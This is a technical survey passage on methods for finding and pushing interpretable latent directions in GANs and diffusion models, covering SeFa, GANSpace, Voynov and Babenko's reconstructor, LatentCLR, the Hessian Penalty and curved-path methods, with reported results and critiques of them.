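SeFa failed to find an eyeglasses direction in PGGAN. Shen and Zhou explain that SeFa looks for directions that cause large variations, and adding eyeglasses isn't a large variation. Yet eyeglasses are easy to name, and an SVM trained on labels found a direction for them in the same generator.

Some useful directions rank well below the top. *Unsupervised Panoptic Interpretation of Latent Spaces in GANs Using Space-Filling Vector Quantization* (2024) examined SeFa's first 25 directions in StyleGAN2's face generator. Gender was number 2, head rotation 5, eyeglasses 8 and age 9, but smile was number 21 and makeup 24. Härkönen and colleagues used principal component 44 for a smile in StyleGAN trained on FFHQ.

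The assumption also depends on how well the first layer predicts the final image. In *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*, Wang and Ponce (2021) tested this in BigGAN and found that later layers also strongly amplified the directions that the first few layers amplified most. This was not true when they shuffled the network's weights, so the agreement between layers comes from training. This agreement supports SeFa's use of the first layer, at least for BigGAN.

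Wang and Ponce also ranked directions by how much a small step in each one changed the output image, as measured by LPIPS. The squared speed of change differed by five to ten orders of magnitude between the strongest and weakest directions. The ranking was similar at different latent codes, especially in BigGAN, which helps explain why one direction can work on many images.

They then asked 185 people to rate directions in PGGAN, BigGAN and two StyleGAN2 generators, one for cats and one for faces. Each trial showed five images before and after a move along the same direction. The second group in the table consists of random directions perpendicular to the 15 strongest.

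| | Ten strongest | Random | Ten weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters who saw a change | 93.5% | 89.8% | 48.5% |
| Perceived size, out of 100 | 70.3 | 66.8 | 61.5 |
| Similarity across the five images, out of 9 | 6.72 | 6.42 | 6.12 |
| Difficulty of describing the change, out of 9 | 4.91 | 4.82 | 5.69 |

The last three rows cover only cases in which the rater saw a change. Wang and Ponce took steps 5 to 10 times smaller along the strongest directions than along the others, so the visible changes were closer in size than the rankings would suggest.

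The strongest directions had slightly more consistent effects than the random ones, but people found them no easier to describe. The results support Wang and Ponce's conclusion that their top directions are perceptually relevant. Ranking directions by effect size is useful mainly for removing weak ones, many of which have no visible effect.

Requiring directions to be perpendicular is another problem, because the age and gender directions that the SVMs found in PGGAN are far from perpendicular. SeFa therefore can't return both exactly. It could return one of them and a modified version of the other, or two mixtures of them.

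Statistical independence doesn't ensure that each direction changes only one property either. Zhang and Schomaker replaced PCA with independent component analysis, arguing that directions for different properties should be independent and not merely uncorrelated. But Härkönen and colleagues found that the principal coordinates of StyleGAN2 faces were already nearly independent: any two shared at most 0.3 bits of information, while each contained between 6.9 and 8.7 bits. Component 1 still changed both head rotation and gender.

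In *Householder Projector for Unsupervised Latent Semantics Discovery*, Song (2023) changed the generator instead. Song replaced the matrix that produces the styles with an orthogonal, low-rank one, then fine-tuned StyleGAN2 or StyleGAN3 for about 1% of the original training steps. Song reports more precise and less entangled directions without a loss of image quality. Unlike SeFa and GANSpace, however, the method requires more training.

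### SeFa and GANSpace compared

Shen and Zhou compared their method with GANSpace on a StyleGAN trained on FFHQ:

| | GANSpace | SeFa |
|---|---|---|
| FID (lower is better) | 7.43 | 7.36 |
| Re-scoring | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Preferred by users | 41% | 59% |

The FID scores are almost equal, which Shen and Zhou expected because both methods use the same generator and editing formula. SeFa did somewhat better on re-scoring, which measures how an edit changes a classifier's attribute scores. In the user study, people looked at 2,000 edits and chose the method that changed a given attribute better. SeFa's lead of 59% to 41% is unlikely to be chance if the judgements were independent, but many edits probably used the same few directions, so one poor GANSpace direction could have lowered GANSpace's share considerably.

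In the example pictures, SeFa preserved identity and skin colour better than GANSpace when turning a head. *Fantastic Style Channels and Where to Find Them*, which proposes a rival method, found that editing gender, age or eyeglasses with either method also changed things like background and position.

Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues compared GANSpace with their own singular vectors on BigGAN. They found that GANSpace's directions were not perpendicular and often repeated the same effect. In theory, PCA on the first linear layer should give perpendicular directions, so the team may have applied GANSpace to a later layer or used different settings. After a step of 3 along each of the first 50 directions, the average LPIPS change was 64% larger with the singular vectors. The singular vectors therefore had stronger effects, though these may not be easier to name.

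The angle between two directions is a poor guide to whether they change the image in the same way. Wang and Ponce point out that adding a weak direction to an axis can rotate the axis a lot while hardly changing its effect. They removed large parts of axes that other researchers had found, and the axes kept their meaning. Comparisons between methods should therefore include the edited images as well as the vectors.

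SeFa is the better choice for speed because it takes less than a second per model. It also found different hairstyles in PGGAN, which would be awkward to label as present or absent. GANSpace takes only 2 minutes on StyleGAN2, so it is worth trying both methods on that model.

### Local components

GANSpace and SeFa each use one set of directions for the whole latent space. *Do Not Escape From the Manifold* (2021) argues that following such directions can move a code out of the region that StyleGAN's mapping network produces. Its alternative, Local Basis, calculates new directions at each code from how w responds to small changes in z.

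LatentGandr, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2026, instead divides the latent space into neighbourhoods and applies PCA within each one. To choose the size of the neighbourhoods, it draws balls of increasing radius around sample codes and measures the variation inside them. Along directions that belong to the data, the variation grows in proportion to the radius. Variation caused by curvature grows with the square of the radius, and noise stays roughly constant. LatentGandr picks a radius at which noise and curvature have little influence, then places balls of that radius until they cover all the samples.

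Li and colleagues tested the method on a dataset of wild animals and estimated that its neighbourhoods have about five dimensions. Six local components reproduced the codes more accurately than eight global ones. Some improvement is expected, because a flat surface fits a small part of a curved space better than it fits the whole space.

They also ran a pilot study in which 15 university students used StyleGAN2 to recreate six target images with both LatentGandr and GANSlider. GANSlider has one slider for each global component. Both interfaces offered eight components. In LatentGandr, users first chose a neighbourhood from a map of small pictures, then explored its components in grids of images.

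The final images were about equally close to the targets, but LatentGandr took more time and interactions. Li and colleagues show a case in which LatentGandr's image looks closer to the target despite a larger measured distance, though one example isn't enough to tell how often this happens. Participants generally found LatentGandr easier to get started with and GANSlider easier for fine adjustments.

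Participants found the controls in both interfaces somewhat unclear. Some sliders changed several features at once or had overlapping effects, and participants suggested adding labels. The study doesn't isolate the effect of local components, because the two interfaces also differed in layout and controls. It gives no evidence that local components produce more accurate results, although they fit the codes better.

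Researchers have also applied both approaches to newer image models. *Self-Attention Decomposition For Training Free Diffusion Editing* (2025) follows SeFa by taking eigenvectors from the weights of a diffusion model's self-attention layers, which relate parts of an image to one another. *Latent-Identity Tuning in Text-to-Image Personalization Models* (2026) applies PCA to the tokens (lists of numbers) that represent a person's identity in a text-to-image model. PCA on all the tokens together gave smooth changes in apparent age but often altered several parts of the face at once. PCA on single tokens gave more local controls, including one for eye colour.

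## Finding axes by training a network to tell directions apart

GANSpace and SeFa rank directions by the size of the change they cause, but large changes are not always easy to name. Voynov and Babenko instead looked for directions whose effects are easy to tell apart. Their method trains a set of directions together with a second network, which takes an image before and after an edit and predicts which direction caused the change. The method needs no labels and no edited images as targets.

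### The directions and the reconstructor

The directions are the columns of a matrix A, which has one row for each number in the latent code and K columns. The second network, called the reconstructor, is a standard ResNet-18 for both BigGAN and PGGAN. Each training example takes four steps:

1. Draw a random code z, a direction number k between 1 and K, and a shift ε between −6 and 6.
2. Generate G(z) and G(z + εaₖ), where aₖ is column k of A.
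3. Give both images to the reconstructor, which returns a probability for each of the K directions and an estimate ε̂ of the shift.
4. Adjust the reconstructor and A to reduce the error, leaving the generator's weights fixed.

The error combines both guesses:

minimise over A and R: E[L_cl(k, k̂) + 0.25 · L_r(ε, ε̂)]

R is the reconstructor, and k̂ is its prediction of the direction. L_cl is the cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct direction. L_r is the absolute difference between the true and estimated shifts. If the reconstructor assigns the correct direction a probability of 0.5 and estimates a shift of 3 as 2.2, the loss is 0.69 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.89. If it instead spread the probability evenly over 120 directions, the first term would be 4.79.

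Training can change the directions as well as the reconstructor, because the gradient passes back through the generator to A. If the directions were fixed, training the reconstructor would only measure how distinct they are. When two columns of A both make a dog larger and brighter, the reconstructor confuses them, and moving the columns until their effects differ reduces the loss.

Reconstructor classification accuracy (RCA) is the share of image pairs for which the reconstructor picks the correct direction out of K. Voynov and Babenko measured RCA for random and coordinate directions by keeping A fixed and training only the reconstructor. They note that a high RCA does not directly mean the directions are interpretable.

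### Shortcuts that training has to avoid

Training could reduce the loss without finding any useful directions. When Voynov and Babenko put no limit on A, its columns often became very long. Adding a fixed vector many times longer than a typical code leaves the original code with little effect, so every starting image turns into almost the same picture. If each direction has its own picture, the reconstructor can identify the direction just by memorising K pictures.

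Voynov and Babenko therefore required each column to have a length of one, which limits the total shift to 6. In some experiments they also required the columns to be perpendicular, which makes A orthonormal. Both versions found similar sets of directions. Unit-length columns can represent more sets of directions, but orthonormal columns gave a more varied set for BigGAN, so they used orthonormal columns for BigGAN and unit-length columns for PGGAN.

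Limiting the length doesn't rule out the shortcut completely, because even a moderate shift along some directions makes all images look alike. The magnitude term, L_r, discourages such directions, because the reconstructor can't distinguish shifts of 2 and 5 if both produce the same picture. If it can recover only the sign of the shift, its best estimate is 3 or −3, with an average error of about 1.5, which adds about 0.37 to the loss.

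In tests on handwritten digits, removing the magnitude term did produce these collapsing directions. Giving it too much weight made most directions have similar effects, such as zooming, perhaps because the amount of zoom is easy to estimate. Voynov and Babenko used a weight of 0.25 in all their experiments. They also raised any shift with a magnitude below 0.5 to 0.5, keeping its sign, because very small shifts hardly change the image.

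For BigGAN, K was 120, the number of dimensions in its latent space. PGGAN's latent space has 512 dimensions, but with K = 512 the reconstructor's accuracy fell noticeably, so Voynov and Babenko chose 200. The accuracy may have fallen because aligned portraits don't vary in 512 ways that a network can distinguish.

### From distinguishable to nameable

Voynov and Babenko reason that if a network can easily tell the directions apart, the directions' effects don't interfere with one another, so each direction probably changes a single factor. They present this as a hope, and the loss doesn't guarantee it.

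Suppose a generator's code has two numbers, one for size and one for brightness. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) each control one property. The directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) are also perpendicular and of length one, but each changes both properties. The first raises or lowers size and brightness together, while the second raises one and lowers the other. A reconstructor can use this difference to tell the two mixed directions apart perfectly, so the loss does not favor the directions that control a single property.

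This ambiguity affects the BigGAN experiment, where the matrix has 120 orthonormal columns in 120 dimensions. Such a matrix is only a rotated set of coordinate axes, and training has to select one of the rotations. Training may still favour directions that each change a single property, because a network can learn to recognise those changes more easily. Voynov and Babenko, who designed the method, give a single example of their own choosing from handwritten digits. The direction at first changed both the digit and the thickness of its strokes, but by the end of training it changed only the thickness.

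Larger changes are also easier to detect. Wang and Ponce compared Voynov and Babenko's axes with the directions along which the image changes fastest. In some of the GANs, the two sets aligned more closely than chance would predict. Voynov and Babenko's method may therefore be finding some of the same strong directions as SeFa, but more slowly.

Testing the inference properly requires images whose true factors are known. In *Learning Disentangled Representation by Exploiting Pretrained Generative Models* (2021), Ren, Yang and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on three datasets of simple objects with three, six and seven known factors. They found directions with several methods, then trained an encoder for each method to recover an image's positions along that method's directions. The table gives the average disentanglement score over 25 runs (the maximum is 1).

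| Method | Cars3D (3 factors) | Shapes3D (6 factors) | MPI3D (7 factors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voynov and Babenko | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| GANSpace | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| SeFa | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Ren and colleagues | 0.27 | 0.71 | 0.29 |

On all three datasets, Voynov and Babenko's method scored far below 1 and below SeFa, although the difference on Cars3D is small compared with the variation between runs. On real faces it did slightly better than SeFa, with 0.549 against 0.534 on a score that rewards edits for leaving other attributes unchanged, but that comparison covered only four attributes. The scores on simple objects also depend on the encoders, and Ren and colleagues were promoting their own method. Still, the results give little support to the idea that distinguishable directions each control one factor.

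Ren and colleagues' method also looks for distinguishable directions, but makes two additions to the training. The first is a loss term that rewards directions that change only one number in the encoder's output. The second stops the training from forcing apart directions that seem to have the same meaning, which they consider common in a latent space with so many dimensions. On Shapes3D, the disentanglement score was 0.63 without these additions and 0.73 with them. When they replaced their comparison of image changes with a classifier that guesses the direction, the score fell to 0.45. These tests used a single random seed.

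### Background removal put to use

One of the 120 directions that Voynov and Babenko found in BigGAN turns the background white and leaves the object in place. A person picked it out by looking through the images. Voynov and Babenko then tested it by using it to make training data for saliency detection, the task of marking the pixels that belong to the main object in a picture.

They generated an image, moved its latent code along the direction and averaged the three colour channels at each pixel of the edited image. Pixels with an average of at least 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1 counted as background, and darker pixels counted as part of the object. They discarded masks in which the object covered less than 5% or more than 50% of the picture. They also used an ImageNet classifier to select the quarter of BigGAN's classes that best matched the photographs in ECSSD, a standard saliency benchmark.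 They then trained a segmentation network to predict the masks from the unedited images.

On real ECSSD photographs, the network's mean absolute error was 0.099, so its prediction for each pixel, a number between 0 and 1, was off by about 0.1 on average. This was competitive with other methods that used only image-level class labels. A follow-up paper, *Object Segmentation Without Labels with Large-Scale Generative Models* (Voynov, Morozov and Babenko, 2020), also reports the overlap between predicted and true objects, which is their shared area divided by the total area they cover. The overlap was 0.65 on ECSSD, and 0.48 and 0.44 on two other benchmarks, DUTS and DUT-OMRON.

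The saliency test is stronger evidence than a page of examples because people outside the project marked the objects in the benchmark photographs. If the direction had often whitened the wrong areas, the network would have been very unlikely to learn to find objects. The result supports the name "background removal" for many images and classes.

An accurate mask doesn't confirm that the object stays the same. A dog could change colour or breed during the edit, and the mask would still be right as long as the dog kept its outline and didn't turn white. Melas-Kyriazi, Rupprecht and colleagues (2021), in *Finding an Unsupervised Image Segmenter in Each of Your Deep Generative Models*, show that good masks don't require an unchanged object. They trained directions to brighten the centre of the image and darken its borders, or the reverse, while keeping the edges of shapes in place. These directions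 change both object and background. They still led to an overlap of 0.71 on ECSSD when used in BigBiGAN, a relative of BigGAN trained without class labels.

Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues found usable directions for separating objects from backgrounds in all twelve GANs they tried, so this separation is not specific to one network or search method. Better generators tended to give more accurate masks. But the researchers found it difficult to change some pixels while leaving others exactly constant, as a perfect background-removal axis would have to.

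The filter on mask size also hides some failures. Images of the class "coral reef" often have no separate object, and Voynov and Babenko's direction blanks the whole picture. The resulting mask contains almost no object, so the filter discards it. The detector's score doesn't cover such images or the other 119 directions.

In the follow-up, Voynov and colleagues no longer needed a person to pick the direction. For each of 120 candidate directions in BigBiGAN, they fitted two fixed colour changes and assigned every pixel to whichever fitted it better. From the 70% of candidates with the best fit, they took the one whose two colour changes differed most. This works for a direction that splits the picture into two regions, but it wouldn't help to recognise one that controls zoom or smiling.

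### LatentCLR

Yüksel, Simsar and colleagues (2021), in *LatentCLR*, replaced the reconstructor with a direct comparison of the changes inside the generator. They move each code zᵢ along each direction k, run the generator as far as a chosen layer, and subtract that layer's output for the original code. The result, fᵢᵏ, is the change that direction k makes to image i. For a batch of N codes and K directions, the loss for one edit is

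−log [ Σ exp(sim(fᵢᵏ, fⱼᵏ)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(fᵢᵏ, fⱼˡ)/τ) ]

The top sum covers the same direction applied to other images, j ≠ i. The bottom sum covers all images and every other direction, l ≠ k. The function sim is the cosine of the angle between two changes, and the constant τ sets how strongly differences in similarity count. The loss is low when a direction changes the features similarly for every image and differently from the other directions.

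This contrastive loss explicitly rewards directions that have the same effect on different images, which is one of the conditions for an interpretable direction. It doesn't prevent a direction from changing several properties at once, because making an object larger and brighter can be just as consistent an effect as making it larger.

Yüksel and colleagues tried both using a fixed vector for each direction and calculating the vector from the starting code. They trained 32 directions on a BigGAN with a 128-number code, which matches BigGAN-deep, using only the class "bulbul", a songbird. Training took about 20 minutes. The directions included zoom, rotation and background removal. Many also worked on other classes, such as zoom on a trench coat and rotation on a goose. A direction that made the bird sit on a branch made a bulldog sit or stand.

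The paper reports that 100 study participants found 82% of the 32 directions semantically meaningful, if uncertain answers count as agreement. On average, participants answered "yes" for 14.4 directions, or 45%, and "maybe" for another 10. All the images came from the bulbul class, so the study didn't test whether the meanings carried over to other classes.

For StyleGAN2 faces, Yüksel and colleagues re-scored 500 images for each attribute. The average smile score was 0.74 before editing. LatentCLR raised it to 0.99 or lowered it to 0.11, compared with 0.99 and 0.05 for GANSpace and 0.89 and 0.50 for SeFa. The three methods' step sizes aren't equivalent, so SeFa's weaker effect could partly come from smaller steps. The test also didn't measure whether other attributes changed.

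### The Hessian Penalty

Peebles, Peebles and colleagues (2020), in *The Hessian Penalty*, start from a different requirement, which is that the effect of one input shouldn't depend on the values of the others. For a single output G, such as the brightness of one pixel, they express it with a second derivative:

∂²G / ∂zᵢ∂zⱼ = 0 for every i ≠ j

If G = 3z₁ + 2z₂, raising z₁ by 1 always adds 3 to G, and the second derivative with respect to z₁ and z₂ is zero. If G = z₁z₂, raising z₁ increases G when z₂ is positive and reduces it when z₂ is negative, and this derivative is 1. The Hessian H is the matrix of all second derivatives of G, and the penalty is the sum of its squared off-diagonal entries.

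Calculating the whole matrix would be slow for a large generator. Peebles and colleagues instead use random vectors v whose entries are all 1 or −1. The variance of vᵀHv over such vectors is exactly twice the penalty. For G = z₁z₂, vᵀHv is 2v₁v₂, which is either 2 or −2. Its variance is 4, and the penalty is 1² + 1² = 2. Three values of the generator are enough to estimate each term:

vᵀHv ≈ [G(z + εv) − 2G(z) + G(z − εv)] / ε²

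Here ε is a small step of 0.1. Two random vectors were usually enough for each training step.

Peebles and colleagues used the penalty in two ways. In PGGAN, they fine-tuned the generator with it so that single coordinates of z became more meaningful. When the training data mixed shoe photographs and line drawings, one coordinate came to control whether the output was a drawing or a photograph. Compared with a PGGAN trained for equally long without the penalty, the fine-tuned model had a better perceptual path length (554 against 3,154) but a worse FID (17.3 against 10.8).

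In BigGAN, they kept the generator fixed and trained an orthonormal matrix of directions, as Voynov and Babenko had done, but they used the penalty as the only loss and had no reconstructor. Searching separately on golden retrievers and churches, they found directions for rotation, zoom and colour. On six golden retrievers, their rotation direction kept the dogs facing the same way as they turned, while Voynov and Babenko's did not. They also admit that some single coordinates of BigGAN's code controlled lighting, colour filtering and background removal better than their trained directions.

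A low penalty doesn't guarantee one factor per direction either. If an output is a weighted sum of the inputs, all its second derivatives are zero, and they stay zero however the axes are rotated. A direction that doesn't change the image also has no interactions, and in some PGGANs the penalty made surplus coordinates stop affecting the image. Conversely, separate properties can interact in the pixels. Changing an object's colour affects different pixels when the object is somewhere else, so even perfect colour and position axes would have a penalty above zero.

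### Contrastive directions in microscope images

*DiffEx* (Bourou, Mahanta and colleagues, 2025) applies LatentCLR's approach to a diffusion model to find which visual features an image classifier relies on. It encodes each image, combines the code with the classifier's score, and uses the result to guide the diffusion model. It trains directions in the space of these codes with a contrastive loss like LatentCLR's, then ranks them by how much each changes the classifier's output. For a classifier that separates male from female faces, short hair and lipstick were among the features that changed the output.

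They also used classifiers that separate treated from untreated cells. For breast cancer cells treated with the toxic compound latrunculin B, one direction removed the cytoplasm and most of the cells, another removed the cytoplasm but kept some nuclei, and a third moved the nuclei closer together. These changes match visible effects of the treatment, so one can check the directions' names against the real images.

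A second experiment used cells treated with nocodazole, which scatters the Golgi apparatus, a structure inside the cell. The directions reproduced the scattering, but they all had the same effect, even though the loss rewards them for being different. Bourou and colleagues suggest that the images, which had only two colour channels, may have varied too little.

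## How far an axis can be pushed

Every axis has a limited useful range. Beyond it, the property the axis is named for stops changing, other properties start to change, or the image degrades. A step can be extreme even when it is small compared with the length of the latent code.

### Step size and code length

BigGAN's 120-number code has a typical length of about 11, the square root of 120, but its position along any single direction has a standard deviation of only 1. A step of 6 therefore takes an average code to a position that about one random code in a billion reaches. The length hardly changes, because nearly all of the code is perpendicular to the step:

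√(120 + 6²) = √156 ≈ 12.5

About 1.5% of random codes are at least that long. The table gives the same calculation for other steps, starting from the middle of the distribution.

| Step | Random codes at least this far out on that side | Length with 120 numbers | Length with 512 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2 | 11.0 | 22.6 |
| 3 | 1 in 740 | 11.4 | 22.8 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 12.0 | 23.2 |
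| 6 | 1 in 1 billion | 12.5 | 23.4 |
| 8 | 1 in 1.6 × 10¹⁵ | 13.6 | 24.0 |

Brock and colleagues trained their final 128×128 model on batches of 2,048 for about 165,000 iterations, which used about 340 million codes in total. Along any given direction, about 100 of those codes would lie beyond 5, and probably none beyond 6. Voynov and Babenko trained their directions with steps of up to 6, then showed human raters images with steps of up to 8. The outermost images came from codes far beyond any used to train the generator.

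Despite these figures, an image may not fail at a step of 6. A step that long in a random direction changes each of the 120 latent numbers by about 0.5, so no single number looks unusual, whereas a step along a coordinate adds the whole 6 to one number. How the image responds depends on the generator's weights and can only be found by testing.

A normal length doesn't guarantee a normal image either. In *Linear combinations of latents in generative models*, Bodin, Stere and colleagues (2024) gave a diffusion model and a related flow-matching model vectors in which every number was the same, scaled to the most likely length. Both models failed to make a proper image, although random codes rescaled to that length worked. GANs may react differently, but rescaling an edited BigGAN code wouldn't move it back much along the axis. After a step of 6, rescaling would reduce its position only to about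 5.3 and would also shrink the rest of the code by 12%.

Brock and colleagues found that BigGAN makes better but less varied images with truncation, which redraws every number in z whose magnitude exceeds a chosen threshold. Truncation also shortens the code, so a step of a given size changes it more. With a threshold of 0.5, a typical code is only about 3.1 long, and a step of 6 supplies 79% of the edited code's squared length, compared with 23% without truncation. Edits of different starting images should therefore look much more alike. A step of 6 that makes a moderate edit in one study can nearly replace the code in another that uses stronger truncation.

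### The distance effect

Shen and colleagues found that a face stops looking like the same person when it is moved too far along an attribute direction. They call this the distance effect and illustrate it with gender in PGGAN. Edits near the boundary between male and female worked well, but those beyond a distance of 5 did not preserve identity. Much further out, the faces looked like extreme examples of the attribute.

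The limit of 5 applies to the code's final position, nᵀz + α, not to the step α. A face that starts at 2 reaches the limit after a step of 3, while one that starts at −2 can move by 7. A slider with the same range for every face will therefore push some too far.

The identity probably changes because the generator responds strongly to this direction and has had little training that far out. The edit does not swamp the original code, since in PGGAN a step of 5 supplies only 25 of the edited code's 537 units of squared length, or about 5%.

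The evidence for the threshold is weak. Shen and colleagues chose 5 themselves, consistent with their calculation that fewer than one code in a million lies beyond it, and they did not measure identity. They argue that the effect doesn't undermine the meaning of the directions, because random sampling almost never produces such codes. This is a fair defence of the linear model, but it doesn't help users who edit at distances up to 8.

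In StyleGAN, their long age edits worked better in W than in Z, although the limit of 5 has no direct equivalent in W.

### Where zoom and shift level off

Jahanian and colleagues measured the limits of the BigGAN directions they had trained to match edited images. They used an object detector to find the position and size of the main object, and FID to check image quality.

The shift directions could move the most common position of the object's centre to anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7 of the image's width or height. When the requested vertical shift exceeded 150 pixels, FID rose sharply. Zooming also had less and less effect as the step grew. Image quality held up for some way beyond the 4× maximum zoom used in training, but FID rose once the requested zoom passed about 8×, in or out.

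The 8× figure refers to the requested zoom rather than the achieved one. If a dog fills a third of the image's width, its detected box can't become more than three times as wide, because the box has to fit in the image. This limit causes some of the levelling off in the detector's measurements.

A second measurement avoids that problem. For 1,000 BigGAN images, Jahanian and colleagues calculated the LPIPS distance between the images at consecutive steps. The image changed most near the starting point for zoom and shift, and at a steady rate for colour and rotation. However, an image can change steadily without changing in the intended way. For example, no step size along the rotation direction would rotate a pizza.

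FID is an imperfect measure of how far an axis can be pushed because it compares sets of images. A set in which every object is huge or off-centre would score worse than ordinary photographs even if each image were flawless. However, the example images become unrealistic at large steps, which suggests that the rise in FID also reflects a loss of image quality.

The limits also depend on the generator and the edit. Recolouring in StyleGAN's W didn't change the structure of the image, as it did in BigGAN. But zooms and shifts in W changed the shapes of objects, and at some zoom settings a face detector found no faces. A range that is safe for recolouring may therefore be unsafe for zooming, even in the same generator.

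### How much the training photographs explain

To test whether variety in the training photographs limits how far a class can move, Jahanian and colleagues calculated how far the average of a property moved between the two ends of the training range:

Δμₖ = μₖ(+α\*) − μₖ(−α\*)

Here μₖ is the average of the measured property for class k, such as the area of the object's box, and α\* is a large step that still kept FID below 22. They compared Δμₖ with the standard deviation of the same property in the ImageNet photographs of that class. The test covered 100 classes, with 200 generated images per class at each end.

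Robins appear at similar sizes in the photographs, and the zoom direction changed their size only a little. Laptops appear at many sizes, and their size changed much more. The table gives the correlations across classes and the share of the variation between classes that each accounts for.

| Property | Straight walk | Non-linear walk |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.59 (35%) | 0.49 (24%) |
| Horizontal position | 0.28 (8%) | 0.49 (24%) |
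| Vertical position | 0.39 (15%) | 0.55 (30%) |
| Size | 0.37 (14%) | 0.60 (36%) |

These correlations are all positive, which supports the idea, but they are weak to moderate. Variety in the photographs explains at most 36% of the differences between classes, and detector errors probably account for some of the rest. The robin and the laptop are extremes of the trend, and many classes fit it less neatly.

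The paper reports p < 0.001 for every slope. With one point for each of 100 classes, a correlation of 0.28 would give a p-value of about 0.005, so the evidence for horizontal shift may be weaker than the paper suggests.

A correlation also can't show that the photographs cause the limit. For that, Jahanian and colleagues changed the training data of a small DCGAN that generates handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They compared three versions:

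- a generator trained on the ordinary digits, with the direction found afterwards
- a generator trained on digits that included zoomed, shifted or rotated copies, with the direction found afterwards
- a generator trained on the same varied digits, with the direction w trained at the same time

The third version minimises the sum of two losses over G and w:

L_edit + L_GAN

L_edit is the squared difference between G(z + αw) and the edited version of G(z). L_GAN is the usual adversarial loss, except that the generated images come from the shifted codes z + αw and the real digits are edited by the same amount. With these losses, the generator can arrange its latent space so that moving along a straight line produces the edit.

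The first version made patchy digits at large steps and sometimes turned one digit into another. Adding edited digits to the training data reduced the error and preserved the digits' structure, and joint training reduced the error further. Because the researchers controlled the data, this is better evidence than the correlations are that variety in the data lets an axis be pushed further.

On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, none of the three versions of the approach produced realistic edits, and joint training did worst. A more varied dataset may well extend the axes of a photograph generator, but this experiment couldn't confirm it.

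### Following a curve

If a straight line leaves the region that the generator knows from training, a curved path might stay inside it for longer. Jahanian and colleagues tried this with a small neural network, NN, that takes the current code and calculates the next move:

zₙ₊₁ = zₙ + NN(zₙ)

The code's length was rescaled after each move. Training matched the result of n moves to an edit n times as large as the edit for one move. Four or five moves covered the same range as the straight walk.

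The straight walk tended to fall short of the requested zoom. The curved walk came closer, but its images looked less realistic and FID rose more along it. Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues later found that these walks end at the same distorted image for every starting code in a class. Their own curved paths, with end-points calculated from the weights, reached plausible images. Using a curved path is therefore not enough by itself, and much depends on how the curve is determined.

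*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) compared paths between pairs of codes in StyleGAN2. Straight lines in Z passed through warped, ambiguous images, and paths based on pixel differences were also poor. Images changed smoothly along paths based on the features of a robust image classifier. The evidence is example pictures of transitions between two images, which is a slightly different task from following an axis.

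#### Directions recalculated in W

The Local Basis method uses the mapping network to calculate a new set of directions at each code. *Do Not Escape From the Manifold* used it to build curved paths by dividing a long move into short steps. After each step, the method recalculates the directions and continues along the one most similar to the previous direction.

The test used a StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ, with moves of up to 12 units in W and 10,000 images for each distance. FID stayed fairly low for short moves along GANSpace and SeFa directions but rose sharply for long ones. It rose much less along the local directions, even when the path followed one in a straight line, so a good part of the gain came from choosing a suitable direction at the start rather than from curving the path.

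The paper also found that local directions were similar at neighbouring codes and much less similar at distant ones, though still more alike than random sets of directions. This helps explain why a single direction can work across W for modest steps but fail for large ones.

*Trained Latent Space Navigation to Prevent Lack of Photorealism in Generated Images* (2023) reports a similar result for several StyleGAN models, using 1,000 random pairs of starting codes and target directions. After 500 small moves, straight paths no longer gave realistic images. The curved paths from Local Basis still did, and so did paths from a new method that keeps each move within a bounded local region. The new method also stayed closer to the requested direction.

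#### WarpedGANSpace

Tzelepis, Tzimiropoulos and Patras (2022), in *WarpedGANSpace*, kept the reconstructor from Voynov and Babenko's method but replaced each fixed direction with one that depends on the code. Each path follows the slope of a function f, made by adding up Gaussian bumps:

f(z) = Σ aᵢ exp(−γᵢ‖z − sᵢ‖²)

Bump i is centred at sᵢ, with height aᵢ and a width that depends on γᵢ. A step of size ε moves the code by ε∇f(z)/‖∇f(z)‖, where ∇f(z) points in the direction in which f rises fastest. Training adjusts the bumps so that the reconstructor can distinguish the paths.

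The bumps come in pairs with opposite heights. For a pair at s and −s with heights a and −a, a very small γ makes both exponentials nearly 1, and the slope becomes

∇f(z) ≈ −2aγ(z − s) + 2aγ(z + s) = 4aγs

The code z cancels out, so the path is a straight line along s. Training can therefore produce a straight path if that works best.

For PGGAN faces, Tzelepis and colleagues compared equal-length paths from 100 starting codes. For each property, they chose the path that correlated with it most strongly and measured how much the property changed along that path.

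| Property | Curved paths | Straight paths, Voynov and Babenko's method | Straight paths, GANSpace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yaw | 43.66° | 18.93° | 17.65° |
| Pitch | 22.53° | 8.27° | 7.48° |
| Smile score | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Hair score | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Race score | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

The curved paths more than doubled the range of head movement without ending further away in latent space, because a curve ends nearer to its starting point than a straight line of the same length. But they barely increased the range for hair over the better straight method, and they had the smallest range for the race score.

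The wider turn also came with changes in identity. Tzelepis and colleagues measured how strongly several scores, including one for facial identity, correlated with position along each path, then scaled the correlations to add up to 1. Identity had a share of 0.52 and yaw 0.32 on the curved yaw path, compared with 0.51 and 0.24 on Voynov and Babenko's straight path. Face-recognition scores tend to fall when a head turns, even when the person stays the same, so the turn itself may account for part of the identity share. Even so, these results give little reason to expect that a 44-degree turn along the curved path preserves identity.

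#### Rayleigh EigenDirections

A path can also take explicit account of what should stay the same. Balakrishnan, Gadde and colleagues, in *Rayleigh EigenDirections (REDs)*, choose two sets of features, such as hairstyle to change and identity to keep. At each code they estimate how both respond to small moves, written as the matrices J_c for the changing features and J_f for the fixed ones. They then look for a small move δ that solves

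maximise ‖J_c δ‖² subject to ‖J_f δ‖² ≈ 0

The method first finds all the moves that leave the fixed features nearly unchanged, then picks the ones that change the other features most.

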